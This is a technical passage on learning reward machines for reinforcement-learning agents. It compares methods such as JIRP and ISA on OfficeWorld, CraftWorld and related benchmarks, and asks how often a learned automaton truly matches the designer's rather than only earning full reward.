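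Such an experiment would need two versions of the question, one in which participants read that a decoration breaks and one in which they see only the letter d. Suppose 70% answer "fail" when they read about the decoration but only 15% do when they see the letter. The second figure gives w = 0.0625, or odds of 15 to 1 against the prohibition. Naming the event would then have changed the odds by a factor of 45, or about 5.5 bits. That part of the prior depends on what the events mean, so it cannot be derived from any measure of an automaton's size or shape.

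## How often learners recover the designer's machine

Researchers who test a learner usually set the task themselves, so they know the correct machine and could count how often the learner returns it. Most report the agent's reward instead, which is weaker evidence that the learner found the correct machine, because an agent can earn the full reward with a different one.

### Four meanings of "recovered"

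The table lists four senses in which a learned machine can match the designer's, from strictest to loosest. The last column gives an example of each for the coffee task, where the designer's reward machine has the states "nothing yet", "has coffee", "done" and "trap". Each example matches the designer's machine in the sense given but not in any stricter one.

| Sense | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
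| Identical | Same states and transitions, up to the names of the states | The designer's table with its states renamed |
| Equal everywhere | Same rewards on every event sequence | Three states, with "done" and "trap" merged |
| Equal where attainable | Same rewards on every sequence the environment can produce | Two states, if an episode ends at delivery or when a decoration breaks |
| Same best policy | Behaviour that is optimal for the learned machine is also optimal for the designer's | A machine that ignores decorations, if no useful route crosses one |

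The two-state machine only has to track whether the agent has coffee, because episodes end when the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration. Its transitions after a delivery are therefore arbitrary. In a building where episodes continue after a delivery, it might reward a second one, which the designer's machine never does.

Each sense implies the looser ones if the agent can see its whole environment. The last implication fails in the cookie domain, where the one-state machine gives every reward correctly but lacks the memory the agent needs.

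A paper can report an optimal policy even when the learned machine differs from the designer's. The convergence theorem of Xu and colleagues compares machines only on attainable sequences, so it covers only the two looser senses of recovery. An optimal policy also uses very few of those sequences, so the machine's errors on the others may never affect it.

The learning rule can also hide errors in the learned machine. JIRP updates the Q-function of the hypothesis's current state with the reward the environment gave, and uses the hypothesis's rewards only to update the Q-functions of the other states. A machine with some wrong rewards can therefore still support a good policy if its states record the right information about the past.

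Testing for the stricter senses of recovery would take little computation. To check whether two machines are equal where attainable, a program can run both alongside the environment and look for a reachable situation in which their rewards differ. For two six-state machines in the office grid, which has 108 cells, there are at most 108 × 6 × 6 = 3,888 situations to check. Comparing the machines without the environment leaves only 36 pairs of states to check.

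### The benchmarks and the size of their machines

Most of this work uses the same few environments. The table lists the state counts of the machines that the researchers regard as correct.

| Benchmark | Environment | Tasks | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld | 9 × 12 grid with coffee, mail, an office, decorations and places A to D | Deliver coffee; deliver coffee and mail; visit A, B, C and D in order | 4, 6 and 6 |
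| CraftWorld | 39 × 39 grid with raw materials, tools and workstations, modelled on the game Minecraft | Ten recipes, such as wood, then toolshed | 3 to 8 |
| WaterWorld | Box with 12 moving balls in six colours | Touch certain colours in a given order | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Cookie domain | Three rooms and a hallway | Press a button, then find and eat the cookie | 1 for the rewards, 4 for a full memory |

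The first three rows follow the version of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, who tested ISA on 16 tasks. The median machine has five states and the largest has eight. The machines for Shehab and colleagues' patrol and block-stacking tasks are similar in size, with three or four nodes.

The same task name can refer to different tasks in different papers. For Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, making a bridge takes iron and wood in either order and then the factory. For Xu and colleagues, it takes wood, iron, wood again and then the factory, in that order. Their results for "the bridge task" are therefore not comparable.

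### JIRP: one machine from one run

Xu and colleagues compare a learned machine with a hand-written one in one task. A car must drive from A to B in a residential area where some roads have priority. At intersections, it must stop for exactly one time step on an ordinary road and must not stop on a priority road. The hand-written machine tracks the road type, whether the car has already stopped, and whether it has broken a rule.

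The paper shows the final machine from one "typical run", which differs from the hand-written one. Xu and colleagues state that the two can be shown equal on all attainable sequences, but they give no proof. They also do not report how the machines from the other nine runs compare with the hand-written one.

Such a difference can arise from the labels. A car that stops at an intersection stays on the same road, so the event "stop" always occurs with "priority" on a priority road and never occurs with it on an ordinary road. No episode can show what the machine should do with the other combinations, so the learner fills them in by convention.

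The other experiments cover four office tasks and four crafting tasks, each an ordered list of two to four events. Only the plank-making task has a further rule, that the agent cannot use the toolshed before it has wood. The paper shows one learned machine for each task but does not report how many of the ten runs ended with an equivalent machine.

JIRP reached an optimal policy within 100,000 steps in the driving task, 150,000 in the office and 400,000 in the crafting grid. Two other methods earned close to zero reward in the driving task for up to two million steps. They reached about 60% of the optimal reward in the office and 50% in the crafting grid.

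These experiments show that state merging can produce useful machines. They do not directly test the rule of choosing the machine with the fewest states, because the greedy merging method they used does not guarantee a smallest machine.

### ISA: reward close to that of hand-written automata

ISA searches for automata with the fewest states, within the limits it places on their form. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran it 20 times per setting and compared its agents with agents given a hand-written automaton from the start. The reward curves were close for most tasks. Agents with learned automata were sometimes slower to reach the same reward, especially when they had to visit A, B, C and D, because the automaton kept changing for longer.

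The researchers do not report how many learned automata matched the hand-written ones in the main experiments. They conclude from the curves that the learned automata represent the structure of the tasks properly, but the curves alone support only the loosest sense of recovery, in the grids used for training. There is some further evidence for ISA, because it checks its automaton at every step of every episode against labels for success, dead end and "not finished".

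The learner stored traces that contradicted an earlier automaton, so the number of stored traces measures how much correction it needed. The next table gives averages for selected tasks. The times and trace counts cover only runs in which the solver finished within its two-hour limit.

| Task | States | Total solver time | Traces stored | Runs that timed out, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 4 | 0.4 s | 8.7 | 0 |
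| Deliver coffee and mail | 6 | 19 s | 29.0 | 0 |
| Visit A, B, C and D | 6 | 163 s | 54.9 | 0 |
| Get gold | 6 | 61 s | 30.6 | 0 |
| Make a bed | 7 | 2,140 s | 37.1 | 5 |
| Make an axe | 7 | 2,990 s | 46.6 | 4 |
| Get a gem | 8 | 6,179 s | 116.8 | 9 |

In CraftWorld, the two seven-state tasks took at least 35 times as long to solve as getting gold, the six-state task. For the eight-state task, at most 11 of the 20 runs can have recovered the right automaton, however recovery is defined, because the other nine timed out. The researchers counted a timed-out run as zero reward throughout, so the average reward curve for that task cannot rise above 55% of the maximum. In the runs that finished, the curves for learned and hand-written automata were similar.

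ISA breaks symmetry by fixing how states are numbered. This speeds up the search without excluding any task, so it affects recovery only by preventing timeouts. The saving grows quickly with the number of states. The three ordinary states of the automaton for A, B, C and D can be numbered in 6 ways, while the gem automaton's six can be numbered in 720.

**Irrelevant events.** The experiments gave ISA all eight kinds of event, although the coffee task needs only three. A condition on an edge can require, forbid or ignore each event, and ISA was set to use only conditions that require at least one. That leaves 3⁸ − 2⁸ = 6,305 possible conditions with eight events and 19 with three. The coffee automaton has five possible edges, each of which may be absent or carry one condition. This gives about 10¹⁹ candidates with all eight events and 3.2 million with the three relevant ones, including some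 nondeterministic candidates that ISA excludes. The difference helps explain why keeping only the relevant events saved so much solver time in the 2019 experiments.

The learner considered only automata without cycles and with at most one edge between any two states. This restriction also gave it correct information about the answer, because all the OfficeWorld, CraftWorld and WaterWorld automata have this form, but a designer's automaton for another task may not have it.

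### What a set of random buildings reveals

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe two ways ISA can return an automaton that is too general. In one office grid, the agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee, so the smallest automaton for that grid requires only a visit to the office. It matches the designer's automaton on every sequence the agent can produce there, but it is wrong in almost any other grid.

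In the second example, the agent also observes a signal that appears exactly when it achieves the goal. The smallest automaton then depends only on this signal, not on the coffee or the office. It fits every possible episode in any building, but it doesn't help the agent find the coffee.

To avoid the first problem and reduce their own influence on the result, the researchers trained each agent on 50 random office grids. They point out that it is easy to design a set of grids from which ISA learns the intended automaton, and that a task without dead ends needs at most one grid for each route to success.

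Random grids leave gaps, however, which one can estimate for the task of delivering coffee and mail. Coffee appears in two cells, mail and the office in one each, and they may share a cell. An automaton that handles every case has six routes to success: coffee then mail, mail then coffee, and one for each way in which items can coincide. If each item lands on a random cell of the 108, these are the chances that a set of 50 grids contains each coincidence at least once:

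| Items in the same cell | Chance that it occurs in 50 grids |
|---|---|
| Coffee and mail | 61% |
| Coffee and office | 61% |
| Mail and office | 37% |
| All three | 1% |

The agent should therefore find about 3.6 of the six routes on average. ISA stored an average of 3.9 successful traces for this task, and the researchers found that this number roughly equals the number of routes to success. The match is not exact because a run can store more than one trace for the same route.

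ISA's preference for automata with fewer rules works against adding an edge that no trace requires. If the designer's automaton includes all six routes, only about one run in a hundred could recover an identical automaton. The learned automaton would still earn full reward in the 50 training grids, but it could fail in a new building where the mail and the coffee machine are in the same cell.

### When the machine serves as memory

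Toro Icarte and colleagues look for a machine that predicts what can happen next, so the right comparison is with a perfect machine rather than the designer's statement of the task. They knew a four-state perfect machine for the cookie domain, but their search allowed up to ten states, so they had no reason to expect it to find the same one. They evaluated the learned machines by reward over 30 runs per domain, with the results described earlier.

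They also compared four search methods on 120 learning problems, giving each method ten minutes. Two were exact solvers, and two were local searches, which improve a machine one transition at a time. A local search that restarts whenever it gets stuck found the best machine, sometimes tied with another method, in 85 cases. The exact solvers did so in 60 and 38 cases. For a million steps of cookie data and a limit of five states, the better exact solver returned a machine that scored 7% worse than the one from the local search. The machine a learner returns can therefore depend on the solver, even when the data and criterion are fixed.

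The costs give indirect evidence about whether the machines had enough memory. In the symbol domain, a sign shows one of three symbols, with a left arrow, a right arrow or no arrow. A machine that remembers the full instruction needs ten states, one for each of the nine possible signs and one for before the agent has read the sign. With a million steps of data, raising the limit from five states to ten lowered the cost by 9%. In the cookie domain, the same increase made almost no difference.

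A low cost doesn't prove that the learner recovered the designer's machine. With enough data, a perfect machine always reaches the lowest cost, but an imperfect one can too, as in the example where a button switches off an invisible force.

### Noisy rewards and noisy events

The work on stochastic reward machines covers tasks where the reward for the same transition varies slightly each time. Its learner looks for a smallest machine whose transitions output random rewards, and provably converges to an optimal policy. In two case studies, it did better than existing methods and a naive way of handling the noise. No learner can recover exact rewards in this setting, so the natural test for equality is whether two machines give the same rewards on average.

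*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* deals with unreliable sensors. In its example, the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. Only two of the 108 cells have coffee, so most readings come from cells without it, and a report of coffee is correct only 65% of the time. By the same calculation, a report of the office, which occupies one cell, is correct 48% of the time.

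The learner draws several possible event sequences from each uncertain trace and gives each sequence a penalty. It then minimises the length of the machine's rules plus the penalties for the sequences the machine gets wrong. As with two-part codes, the best machine may contradict some traces, and a rare but genuine route to success may look like noise.

To keep such routes, the method adds artificial traces generated from its current machine. It lists every path to success or failure, along with every version that leaves out some of the steps, and uses the machine to label each one. A machine for visiting A, B, C and D that allows A to coincide with B and C with D has four successful paths, which yield up to 32 such traces. This preserves rare knowledge but can also preserve mistakes. If the current machine counts a broken decoration as success, the artificial traces carry that error into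 the next round of learning, where real traces have to outweigh them.

The method assumes that the agent always knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. The experiments again compared performance. Under several levels of sensor noise, agents using the method did about as well as agents with hand-written machines and better than a neural network that had to remember past events by itself.

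### Who measured recovery

| Work | Scale of the tests | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, driving | 10 runs | One learned machine against the hand-written one | Different, but stated to be equal where attainable |
| Xu and colleagues, office and crafting | 10 runs for each of 8 tasks | Reward | Optimal policy |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | 20 runs per setting, 16 tasks | Reward against agents with hand-written automata | Close, except where the solver timed out |
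| Toro Icarte and colleagues | 30 runs for each of 3 domains | Reward, and cost of predictions | Optimal or nearly so in two domains |
| Stochastic reward machines | 2 case studies | Reward | Better than earlier methods |
| *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* | Discrete and continuous tasks, several noise levels | Performance against agents with hand-written machines | About equal |

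None of these results shows how often a learner recovers the designer's machine. The driving task comes closest, but it gives one machine from one run. Shehab and colleagues went further in their patrol and block-stacking tasks. Their solver listed every transition graph that fitted the data, so they could check whether all of them matched the true one apart from state names.

Even counting recoveries over the usual number of runs would give an imprecise estimate. If a learner recovered the designer's machine in all 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it did so in all of only ten runs, the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

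### What a benchmark of small automata can show

Good results on these benchmarks show that a learner can find a small machine when a small machine is correct. They also show how many corrections the learner needs and at what size the solver becomes too slow. These facts about algorithms are useful and hard to get from theory, whose bounds are far too pessimistic.

The results are much weaker evidence that designers' tasks tend to have small machines. OfficeWorld and WaterWorld come from the 2018 work that introduced reward machines, so their tasks were meant to have compact ones. CraftWorld has a separate origin, but its recipes are also short sequences. A learner that prefers small machines has an advantage on such tasks, much as a Bayesian learner does when the test cases come from its own prior. The benchmarks cannot measure this advantage because they include no tasks with many exceptions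 or with large machines that people would still find natural.

The 16 tasks used to test ISA also contain very few prohibitions. Thirteen have none, and the other three share one rule, which is not to step on a decoration. Breaking that rule ends the episode, and the learner receives a label for the dead end. The smallest machine makes some of its worst errors when it lacks a trap state, and this design makes that omission unlikely. A learner could pass all 16 tests and still miss a prohibition whose violation does not end the episode.

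In a more informative benchmark, people would describe tasks without thinking about automata, and researchers would translate the descriptions into automata afterwards. The tasks would include harmless events, forbidden events and violations after which the episode continues. The researchers would train the learner in one set of buildings, then count how often its machine matches the designer's on attainable sequences in new ones. They could repeat the test with the fewest-states rule, a two-part code and a cautious rule to compare how often each recovers the task.
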